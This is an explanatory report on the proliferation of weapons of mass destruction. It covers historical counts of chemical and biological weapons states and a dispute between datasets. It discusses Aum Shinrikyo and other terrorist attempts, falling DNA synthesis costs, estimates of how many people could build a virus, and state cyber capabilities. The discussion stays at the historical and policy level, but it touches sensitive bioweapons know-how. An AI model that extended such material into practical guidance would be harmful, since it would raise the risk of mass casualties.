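| Year | States with chemical weapons | States pursuing or possessing biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 4–7 | 6–7 |
| 1970 | 5–8 | 5–6 |
| 1980 | 4–8 | 4–5 |
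| 1989 | 10–14 | 6–7 |
| 2000 | 5 | 4–5 |
| 2010 | 4 | 4–5 |

The number of states with chemical weapons barely changed for 35 years. Britain gave up its weapons in 1957, a year after Israel acquired some. Egypt had chemical weapons from 1963 and used them in Yemen's civil war. Then seven states acquired them between 1983 and 1989: Iraq, Syria, Iran, South Africa, Yugoslavia, Libya and North Korea. Iraq used them most. It made about 130,000 chemical munitions between 1981 and 1991 and fired or dropped more than 101,000, at first against Iran's larger army and later against civilians as well.

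### What American officials said

In February 1989 the director of the CIA, William Webster, told a Senate committee that as many as 20 countries, most of them in the Third World, might be developing chemical weapons. He said that ten or more, which he did not name, were working on biological weapons, according to *CIA Chief Cites Firms’ Weapons Aid to 3rd World* (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

Official figures had been climbing for several years. In 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said more than 15 nations had chemical weapons. By 1990 a later defence secretary, Dick Cheney, put the number of foreign countries with confirmed or suspected chemical programmes at 23. A year later he predicted that 30 countries would have chemical weapons by 2000. By Poor Toulabi's dates, five countries had them that year, or eight counting the United States, India and South Korea, which had declared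 their stockpiles and were waiting to destroy them.

Officials seldom explained what they were counting. In 1989 William Burns, who ran the US arms control agency, told senators that around 20 states had a chemical industry large enough to make a militarily significant quantity of lethal agents, but that only five or six had stockpiled that much. Later that year Richard Clarke of the State Department told a conference that 22 nations had chemical weapons "in their inventories, controlled by the military and ready for use". Within days he and his deputy told reporters that the same 22 were suspected of having the weapons or of being able to have them.

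Even so, the warnings had some basis. On Poor Toulabi's dates, as many as 14 states had chemical weapons in 1989, and Egypt and France were pursuing them, for a total of up to 16. Webster's figure of 20 was therefore too high by a quarter, or by about half if he meant to exclude the United States, the Soviet Union and France. He was right that the number had been rising fast. His estimate for biological weapons was less accurate, as Poor Toulabi finds at most seven active programmes.

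### The declared stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, gives a firmer count. Its members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and Chemistry World's *World's declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job* explains that the treaty also bans new production. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the destruction. Eight states declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. After the United States destroyed its last munitions, the OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that none of the declared stockpiles remained. They had totalled 72,304 tonnes, most of it Russian or American.

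The eight declarations give a minimum for the number of states that had chemical weapons in the late 1980s, while Webster's estimate of 20 was closer to a maximum. The eight exclude Iran, Yugoslavia and South Africa, which had ended their programmes by the time the treaty took effect. They also exclude Israel, which signed the treaty but did not ratify it, and Egypt and North Korea, which never signed.

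Some members may also have declared less than they had. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up a stockpile. But its forces kept using chemical weapons in the civil war, and the OPCW never accepted its declaration as complete. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 still had to find what remained. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, but Western governments blamed it for nerve-agent attacks on the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. No state now admits to having chemical weapons, but Israel, North Korea, Russia, Egypt and Syria are suspected to varying degrees, so the true number could be from zero to five.

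### The dispute over the data

In their 2014 article *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang published the first dataset of chemical and biological weapons programmes. They wanted to test the popular idea that states turn to these weapons because they cannot get nuclear ones. Poor Toulabi argued that their data greatly overcounted the programmes, and built a replacement.

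| | Horowitz and Narang, 1945–2000 | Poor Toulabi, 1946–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| Possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| Pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| Possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of starting year. Horowitz and Narang list seven of their 31 chemical possessors, including Germany, Japan and Greece, only for 1945, so a dataset that begins in 1946 leaves them out. Without those seven, Horowitz and Narang's total is 24, compared with 18 in the other dataset.

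The two datasets disagree much more about pursuit. Poor Toulabi removed 20 of the 33 states that Horowitz and Narang had listed as pursuing chemical weapons, most of them developing countries. He criticizes them for never defining pursuit or possession and so adopting whatever their sources meant by those terms. For example, Horowitz and Narang list Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994. One of their two sources says the Afghan government was mainly accused of letting Soviet forces keep and use such weapons there, and says it is "highly unlikely" that Afghanistan had any capability of its own.

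Horowitz and Narang also preferred American government information when sources conflicted, because it presumably reflected intelligence. Much of that information came from lists that repeated earlier lists. The Office of Technology Assessment compiled one by recording the countries named in other publications, and warned that the result was "in no way to be considered authoritative". Horowitz and Narang used this list as their main or only source for eight cases of chemical pursuit and four of biological pursuit. They dated all of these cases from 1988 to 1993, although the list gave no dates. They also recorded Iraq as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, although the American report they cited found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

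Poor Toulabi's totals are more reliable because he defines his terms and explains his decision on each country. They could still be too low. He concedes that he found too little evidence of a programme in some countries, which doesn't show that they had none. Neither dataset includes Albania, which declared a chemical stockpile in 2003. His total of six states with biological weapons, however, seems to include China, whose status he could not determine.

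The evidence for the "poor man's atomic bomb" also depends on the choice of data. Horowitz and Narang estimated how likely a country was, in any given year, to start pursuing one type of weapon if it already had or wanted another. Once a state had nuclear weapons, its estimated chance of starting to pursue chemical ones fell almost to zero, which they took as support for the idea that nuclear weapons satisfy the demand for chemical ones. Poor Toulabi attributes this result to Horowitz and Narang's data, in which every nuclear-armed state already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb, so none could start pursuing them afterwards. When he ran the same analysis on his own data, nuclear weapons had no statistically significant effect on the pursuit of chemical or biological ones.

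With so few cases, that result cannot rule out a connection, and Poor Toulabi doubts that regression suits such rare events. Iraqi officials did describe their biological weapons as a stopgap while they worked on a nuclear bomb. But the idea doesn't fit the list of holders well. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had chemical weapons, as did several states that could have afforded a nuclear programme but never started one.

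### Biological programmes

Carus lists 23 certain, probable and possible cases. The earliest is Germany, which ran the first organised campaign, a sabotage operation during the First World War. No programme was active in 1920, and possibly eight were active in 1990. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) puts the total since 1900 at about two dozen and the peak at ten, in the late 1970s. It draws partly on unpublished research and does not list the ten, so it is hard to tell why the peak differs from Carus's earlier count.

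Other counts are lower. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, says that at least 12 countries have had programmes. A table in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which draws on two historical reviews, names 11. Counting only well-documented programmes thus gives a total about half as large as including probable and possible ones.

The number of states pursuing biological weapons now seems to be small. Cross and Carus say the number assessed to be pursuing them is at an all-time low, which cannot be literally true if there were none in 1920. In April 2025 the US government judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and that Iran still intended to research and develop biological agents for offensive use. It also had concerns about Chinese activities. That makes two programmes, or at most four if Iran and China are counted.

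Most of the programmes in any of these counts could not have killed on a large scale. Cross and Carus write that most had fewer than 100 staff and never had effective weapons, and that only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread biological agents over large areas. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) likewise calls these two programmes the largest and most advanced ever organised and most of the others small and crude. Poor Toulabi finds that only these two aimed to cause casualties on the scale of nuclear weapons and had the size and sophistication to do it. Iraq's programme employed about 100 people and filled some 225 bombs and warheads, of types poorly suited to spreading biological agents. Rhodesia and South Africa wanted poisons mainly for assassinations, sabotage and use against guerrillas.

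At the threshold of 100,000 deaths, two states count as having a catastrophic biological capability until around 1970, when the United States gave up its weapons, and one state counts after that. Both already had nuclear weapons, so including biological weapons adds no states to the list of those with a catastrophic capability. This count is a judgement that no war has tested. Japan may be an exception. Its attacks on China during the Second World War were the only large-scale use of biological weapons. Historians still dispute how many people died, but the highest estimates would put Japan over the threshold too.

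Chemical weapons did increase the number of states able to reach the lower threshold of 1,000 deaths, as Iraq did at Halabja. Up to eight of the 14 possible chemical holders in 1989 had no nuclear weapons. By 2010, on Poor Toulabi's dates, Syria was the only chemical holder without nuclear weapons. The other three holders, Israel, Russia and North Korea, all had them.

### The Soviet programme after the ban

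The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection system. Cross (2021) explains that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspectors on its territory.

The Soviet government was already planning to break the ban. Its military leaders had begun to lose interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s, once their nuclear force was well established. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, changed their minds with a paper on the military uses of new biotechnology. A secret decree started the modern programme in 1971. Two years later, after signing the convention, the government created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that hid much of the work.

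The Soviet programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, compared with about 3,400 in the American programme during the Cold War. It was still growing in 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year plan that would cost a billion dollars.

Western governments were slow to see how large the Soviet programme was. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, recalls that after the American renunciation and the treaty, these governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire or move on. The US Defense Intelligence Agency did warn, in a report now declassified, that the Soviet effort was too large for any peaceful or protective purpose. But Cross and Carus say American intelligence still grossly underestimated the programme near the end of the Cold War, at about the time officials were overstating the number of countries with biological weapons.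 A count of programmes also misses this kind of change, because the Soviet Union was one entry in both 1970 and 1987, although its capabilities had grown enormously.

### Why states gave the weapons up

Several governments decided that the weapons were not worth having. The United States concluded in 1969 that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack, including a biological one. Changes in budgets and defence priorities also helped end the British, French and Canadian biological programmes between the 1950s and 1969. Iraq closed its first biological project in 1978, mainly because it had made too little progress. Cross and Carus argue that so few states have biological weapons mainly because the weapons lack military value, and that governments readily sign treaties against weapons they consider useless.

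Davis disputes part of this argument. He writes that the American programme succeeded in producing usable weapons, although President Nixon's announcement in 1969 left the impression that it had failed. The argument is also weaker for chemical weapons. Iraq found them useful enough to use for years, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of tonnes of them until the end of the Cold War.

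The chemical treaty seems to have made more difference than the biological one. Poor Toulabi compared combinations of conditions across the programmes in his dataset and found that membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention was sufficient on its own to end pursuit or possession. In his data, China, India, South Korea and the United States all stop being possessors in 1997, the year the convention took effect. This result is partly due to his definitions, because he treats possession as over once a state declares its weapons and places them under international supervision, which the treaty requires. But the members then destroyed the weapons while inspectors watched.

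He found no state that gave up biological weapons as a direct result of the 1972 convention. By his dates, Iraq, Rhodesia and South Africa all began programmes within a decade of its signing, although he thinks the treaty may have discouraged others. Attempts to add inspections to the treaty have failed, partly because the same laboratories and equipment can be used for medicine or weapons. Smithson argues, against the common view, that biological inspections can work. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological programme among its civilian facilities and forced the government to admit that it had made biological agents and loaded them into weapons. But the United Nations had imposed those inspections on a defeated country, and few governments would voluntarily give inspectors the same powers.

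Other programmes ended with the governments that ran them. The white minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa shut theirs down before majority rule, partly so that their successors would not inherit them. Yugoslavia's army hurriedly closed its chemical programme as the country broke up. Libya, by contrast, gave up its chemical and nuclear programmes in 2003 in exchange for an end to sanctions and better relations with the West.

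Some states also lost the outside help they had depended on. Canada's biological research was so closely tied to the American programme that it ended in the same year, 1969. Webster testified in 1989 that Libya had relied on West German and Japanese companies to build its main chemical weapons plant. There is less evidence that losing such help ended programmes than there is for the other causes, since few governments have recorded why they stopped.

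## How close have groups and individuals come to mass-casualty weapons?

No private group or individual has killed 1,000 people with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Some writers expect that to change because they think technology steadily lowers the number of people needed to kill a given number of others. The political scientist Daniel Deudney calls the eventual result "omniviolence". Émile Torres, a philosopher who then wrote as Phil Torres, took up the idea in the Nautilus article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019). In one scenario, which Torres takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people program and launch ten million tiny armed drones. If a tenth of the drones found a target, three people would have killed a million. Torres acknowledges that new technology may empower attackers less than expected, or that defences may stay ahead.

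In *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment warned that these weapons gave "even subnational groups" the ability to kill on a huge scale, and that modern technology and trade could enable many more actors to acquire them.

The ratio depends on who counts as a killer. Twelve men flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima, but more than 100,000 people had worked on the bomb. Russell's three attackers would also depend on the factories that make drones. The thesis is really that small groups will be able to buy what only large organisations could once make. Aum Shinrikyo tried harder than any other private group to do that.

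### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. The fullest account of its biological work comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, that interviewed senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek reviews the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and dates the cult's turn to mass killing to 1990, when it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. After the defeat, Asahara decided to bring about the apocalypse he had long predicted.

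Aum could afford to pursue mass-casualty weapons. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion. Iraq's biological programme cost about $80 million and South Africa's about $30 million, so the cult spent roughly as much as a small state programme. But it divided the money among several kinds of weapon. It bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, and one senior member reportedly travelled to Russia eight times in 1994 looking for a nuclear bomb to buy.

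Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research in virology. Another senior member was a doctor. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

Aum first tried to make botulinum toxin. In 1990 its members sprayed large volumes of liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. The cult dismantled its facilities that autumn because it feared a police raid, then started again in 1992 with anthrax. In 1993 it released tonnes of material from the roof of one of its buildings and from a truck. Neighbours complained of the smell, and the police collected samples but did not test them until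 after the subway attack two years later. There were no known human casualties, even among members who accidentally breathed the material in.

Bleek thinks Aum most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, he argues, it would probably have failed at a later stage. Endo was trained in viruses, but both projects required experience with bacteria. The leaders also had short attention spans and went into mass production without evidence that what they were producing was harmful. Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

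Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It built a factory designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges hearing a lawsuit against it. Eight people died and 140 were injured, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. An accident that summer disabled the factory. When Aum learned in March 1995 that the police were about to raid its premises, it attacked five subway trains in central Tokyo with a hastily made batch of sarin. The agency counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*, from Jiji Press, gives 14 dead. The additional victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, according to iNFOnews.ca's *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025).

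Aum wanted to start a war that would end civilisation, and its two main sarin attacks killed 22 people. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau 2001) concludes that mass-casualty biological attacks may be far harder than many people had alleged. Bleek broadly agrees but thinks the cult's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. The sarin factory never reached its planned output, so the subway attack is a poor guide to what Aum could have done with another year and no police raid.

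### The anthrax letters and al-Qaeda

Bruce Ivins, the scientist suspected of sending the anthrax letters in 2001, had no organisation behind him, but he had the training and access that Aum lacked. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, and the FBI concluded that he had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

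The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, so the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. If the FBI was right, one person did what a cult with tens of millions of dollars could not, but a government had trained him and given him access to the material. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger from insiders in state laboratories than of the spread of cheap technology.

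Al-Qaeda wanted to cause mass casualties, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called it a religious duty to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian biology graduate, had spent several months trying to grow anthrax for the group in Afghanistan. The American invasion in late 2001 cut that work short. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, describes al-Qaeda's programme as "initial research efforts only".

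Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001 by hijacking airliners. Righetti cites estimates that the plot cost about $900,000 in today's money, or about $300 per death. Aum's weapons programmes cost about $2.7 million for each person killed in its two main sarin attacks. The comparison understates al-Qaeda's costs because the plot's budget excludes its training camps and the aircraft, but the difference is still enormous.

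| Attack | Attackers | Deaths | Deaths per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto and Tokyo, sarin, 1994–95 | About 12 | 22 | About 2 |
| Oklahoma City, truck bomb, 1995 | 2 | 168 | 84 |
| United States, hijacked airliners, 2001 | 19 | 2,977 | About 157 |
| United States, anthrax letters, 2001 | 1 (suspected) | 5 | 5 |
| Norway, bomb and guns, 2011 | 1 | 77 | 77 |

In these five attacks, conventional means killed far more people per attacker than chemical or biological weapons did. Five attacks cannot establish a trend, and the thesis is about what future attackers will be able to do. But these cases offer little support for the claim that advanced weapons have already reduced the number of attackers per death.

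Less famous cases follow the same pattern. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Success here means obtaining a harmful substance, which falls far short of being able to kill 1,000 people. The success rate was 45 per cent overall, but only 20 per cent for biological weapons (26 of 130) and 26 per cent for individuals (21 of 82). These rates may be too high, because researchers are more likely to hear about attempts that succeeded.

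Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh carried out the biological attack with the most victims on Carus's short list, giving more than 750 people food poisoning in Oregon in 1984 but killing nobody. Islamic State later made and used mustard agent in Iraq and Syria, where it governed territory like a state, but killed few people with it. Carus (2015) found in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that some supposed biological attacks never took place or have little evidence behind them.

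### The argument from tacit knowledge

Aum had money, equipment and scientific papers, and still failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks this is typical. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* and in the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea, she emphasizes tacit knowledge, which scientists mostly pick up by working beside people who have it, and how a programme is organised. A programme has to keep its specialists together and get them to share what they know, which is hard for a secretive group that fears arrest. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence analysts assess biological threats, has likewise argued that analysts focus too much on materials and published methods and too little on the people who must make them work.

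On this view, cheaper equipment and freely available papers do not by themselves enable someone to make biological weapons. Analysts have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would put these weapons within reach of amateurs, but no amateur has yet killed large numbers of people with them. Experts often told Righetti that, in their experience, experiments that work in one laboratory frequently fail in another until somebody adapts them, and that new students can take months to get a procedure right even under supervision.

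Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, presumably Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in 2011. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical chemistry without a teacher, but it is weaker evidence about biology. Bleek argues that tacit knowledge matters more for growing organisms and keeping them alive than for making chemicals, and Aum's results fit that distinction. Breivik's manifesto also recommended anthrax, but there is no evidence that he ever obtained any.

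A better objection to the tacit-knowledge argument is that many of its case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory work has become simpler since. People also differ widely in how fast they learn, so the average student's struggles may not show what the most able could do. Harvard's Belfer Center expects AI models to replace some tacit knowledge, though only experiments with people can show how much.

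### Cheaper DNA and bought-in skills

In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Congress that the cost of synthetic genes had since fallen by a factor of a thousand in under twenty years (*Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, 2021). The cost of sequencing, or reading DNA, has also fallen steeply. In 2017 a small company, Tonix, synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people. Kallenborn and Ackerman treat this as a sign of how far the skill and resources needed for such work had declined.

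A researcher who once needed the skill to build a gene by hand can now order it from a company. Machines may bring some of this work back into individual laboratories. The Institute for Progress's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) describes devices the size of a small refrigerator that make short strands of DNA, and predicts that later models will be more capable and easier to obtain.

New techniques also reach less skilled people fairly quickly. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, reports that other laboratories typically took one year to reproduce an advance from a leading laboratory. Undergraduates could do it after about five years, and secondary-school students after 12 or 13. But these people worked openly, with teachers and proper equipment. An attacker who has to hide would probably take longer and may never master the technique.

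In the 1990s, Endo's training in virology was of little use to Aum, which was working with bacteria. The cult was interested in the Ebola virus but never obtained it. Esvelt argues that someone with Endo's education and resources could now build viruses that were out of the cult's reach. If he is right, the same training now makes a person much more dangerous, as the thesis predicts. But his argument applies to trained virologists, and Endo was one of a small number of people with that training.

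### How many people have the skills?

Esvelt has published two estimates. For his testimony in December 2021, he started from the more than two million people worldwide who had earned a doctorate or equivalent degree in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had relevant laboratory training, and that one in twenty of those had enough skill to make a virus. That leaves about 5,000 people. Neither fraction came from a survey, and the total depends heavily on both. It would be 20,000 if each were one in ten, and 800 if each were one in fifty.

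Esvelt's estimate of November 2022 was "perhaps 30,000". He started from the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates that American universities had awarded in 20 years and added three times as many scientists from other fields who work with viruses. He then multiplied the total of 10,000 by three because the United States trains about a third of such scientists. The estimate rose sixfold in eleven months because he had changed his method, not because the number of capable people had grown that much. The second version assumes that practically everyone with the right doctorate has the skill. Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* calls it a "back-of-the-napkin" estimate and adds that these scientists would still need someone to supply the DNA.

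Both figures describe people who could make a known virus, but that ability does not mean they could start a pandemic. Esvelt told Congress that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a virus that could credibly be expected to cause a new pandemic. He warned that research might identify such a virus and that thousands of people would then be able to make it, which makes them latent actors in the terms used for nuclear weapons.

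Righetti's estimate is larger and more elaborate. He considers three groups with enough money to try, and judges what share of each could make a virus such as influenza in a working laboratory.

| Group | People | Share who could succeed | Number who could succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% (5–50%) | 33,000 |
| Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% (0.1–4%) | 250,000 |
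| Others | 200 million | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) | 130,000 |

The last column comes from Righetti's simulations, so it doesn't exactly match the product of the other two. After allowing for obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police, he estimates 89,000 people, with a 90 per cent range from 23,000 to 405,000. His figure for people with doctorates is close to Esvelt's 30,000. But over 90 per cent of the people in the last column have no doctorate in biology, and he had very little evidence about them. When he wrote, he knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts perform such laboratory work.

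He relied instead on expert opinion, including a survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters with strong records. Their answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. Published and survey estimates of the success rate for science graduates ranged from zero to 5 per cent, while a rough comparison with error rates in other technical work gave 0.02 per cent. Among 20 million graduates, 0.02 per cent is 4,000 people and 5 per cent is a million.

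Righetti's success rates already allow for people who give up. He estimates that only about 8 per cent of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for a year. Most would probably give up or turn to an easier weapon, as Aum did when it chose sarin. In the survey's median answers, nearly two-thirds of the successes among science graduates would come from people who persisted for at least a year.

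It is even harder to estimate how many of these people would want to kill on a large scale. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt put the chance that someone would release a newly identified pandemic virus at between 0.5 and 3 per cent a year. He said the figure was hard to judge because he knew of only one person in history, Endo, who would definitely do it if he were active today.

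## How many actors can do catastrophic damage by cyberattack?

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or bomb material, and software costs almost nothing to copy. Many governments and criminal groups, and some individuals, can break into computer networks. Yet no known cyberattack has killed 1,000 people, and investigators have firmly linked very few deaths to cyberattacks.

### From intrusion to lethal damage

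In an intrusion, an attacker gains access to a computer system, usually to steal data. A disruptive attack stops the system from working, which can cost a company or a country a great deal of money. To kill people, an attacker must usually make machinery fail dangerously or keep a hospital from treating patients.

Most serious cyber incidents fall well short of catastrophic damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*. The worst 18 were rated "highly significant", one grade below a national emergency.

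| Attack | Main effect | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | None |
| Ukrainian electricity grid, 2015 | Cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours | None |
| WannaCry, worldwide, 2017 | Disabled more than 200,000 computers | None established |
| NotPetya, worldwide, 2017 | Cost about $10 billion | None established |
| Synnovis, London, 2024 | Delayed blood tests at several hospitals | One, in part |

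Synnovis runs blood tests for London hospitals. In 2025 one of those hospitals confirmed that a long wait for a test result during the cyberattack on Synnovis had contributed to a patient's death. Statistical studies suggest that such deaths are more common than individual investigations show. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had killed between 42 and 67 American hospital patients from 2016 to 2021. They studied only patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, so the full toll was probably higher. The deaths were spread across many attacks, none of which came near the mass-casualty threshold.

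Officials discuss a long power cut more than any other way a cyberattack could cause mass death. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off electricity to more than four million homes and businesses in Texas, some of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. An attack would probably have to cause a longer or wider blackout to kill 1,000 people. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut off about a twentieth as many customers as the Texas storm did, and engineers restored the supply within hours.

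Industrial accidents show that a failure at a single plant can reach the threshold. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984. In 2017, after a Saudi petrochemical plant shut down unexpectedly, investigators found malware in its emergency safety system. The American government later blamed a Russian state research institute. Nobody was hurt, and it is unclear whether the attackers wanted to cause an explosion, but no other publicly known cyberattack has come as close to deliberately causing a fatal accident.

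### Counting the states

Published counts of cyber-capable states range from 15 to more than 80 because they measure different things. In January 2017, American intelligence chiefs told the Senate that more than 30 countries were developing offensive cyber capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a public list of cyber operations that names 34 countries as suspected sponsors since 2005. The political scientist Max Smeets wrote in 2022 that more than 40 states had publicly set up a military cyber command. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, assessed only 15 countries in 2021 and put the United States alone in its top tier.

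| What is counted | Number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developing offensive capabilities, late 2016 | More than 30 | US intelligence |
| Suspected of sponsoring operations since 2005 | 34 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Have announced a military cyber command, 2022 | More than 40 | Smeets |
| Assessed for overall cyber power, 2021 | 15, with one in the top tier | IISS |

The Council's list comes closest to counting who has carried out cyberattacks, though it depends on what victims and security companies make public, and most of the operations on it are espionage. Smeets's figure is closer to a count of governments that want an effective cyber command. He argued that governments underestimate the time, people and money this takes, so many of the 40 could probably do little in a war.

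None of these figures measures the ability to kill. Public evidence of attacks that broke machinery or cut off electricity points mainly to the United States, Israel and Russia. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis. This resembles nuclear latency, since China would have much of what such an attack requires without having carried one out. But a government can inspect an enrichment plant more easily than it can find every intruder in its networks, and a victim that finds an intruder can remove its access.

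### Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

Stuxnet is the best-known case of software that destroyed equipment. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it to slow Iran's nuclear programme, though neither has admitted it. It damaged about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then at the Natanz enrichment plant. It also spread to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but did almost no damage outside Natanz because its makers had designed it for that plant.

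The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2013 that Stuxnet's precision required detailed intelligence about Natanz, specialist engineers and extensive testing, which only a strong state could bring together. Even so, Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. Lindsay concluded that cyber weapons add somewhat to the power of strong states but do little to help weak ones cause physical damage. The obstacle he describes is similar to the lack of tacit knowledge that stopped Aum Shinrikyo, except that attackers need to understand the target as well as the weapon.

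Attacks that don't need such precision spread much more easily. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. The following month the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to reach computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, and estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. A later study of hospital records found no increase in deaths, though the researchers called mortality a crude measure of harm.

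The Shadow Brokers gave anyone with an internet connection a tool that a leading intelligence agency had spent almost a year developing, and the agency still had its own copy. No government has ever lost control of a nuclear weapon in this way. The tool quickly lost value because Microsoft had released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack, which harmed only those who had not installed it. A leak can increase the number of capable actors overnight, and software updates can reduce it over the following months.

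NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, used the same leaked tool. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which had aimed it at Ukraine. It spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many others, and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The attack spread much further than the attackers needed, so an actor may cause far more harm than it intends or could achieve deliberately.

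### Buying the capability

A government that cannot build its own hacking tools can buy them. Companies such as Israel's NSO Group sell spyware, which secretly copies messages and other data from a target's phone. The seller finds the software flaws, builds the tool, trains the customer's staff and updates the product when phone makers fix the flaws, so the customer mostly just has to choose whom to watch. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhone users, plus a $500,000 setup fee, which almost any state can afford.

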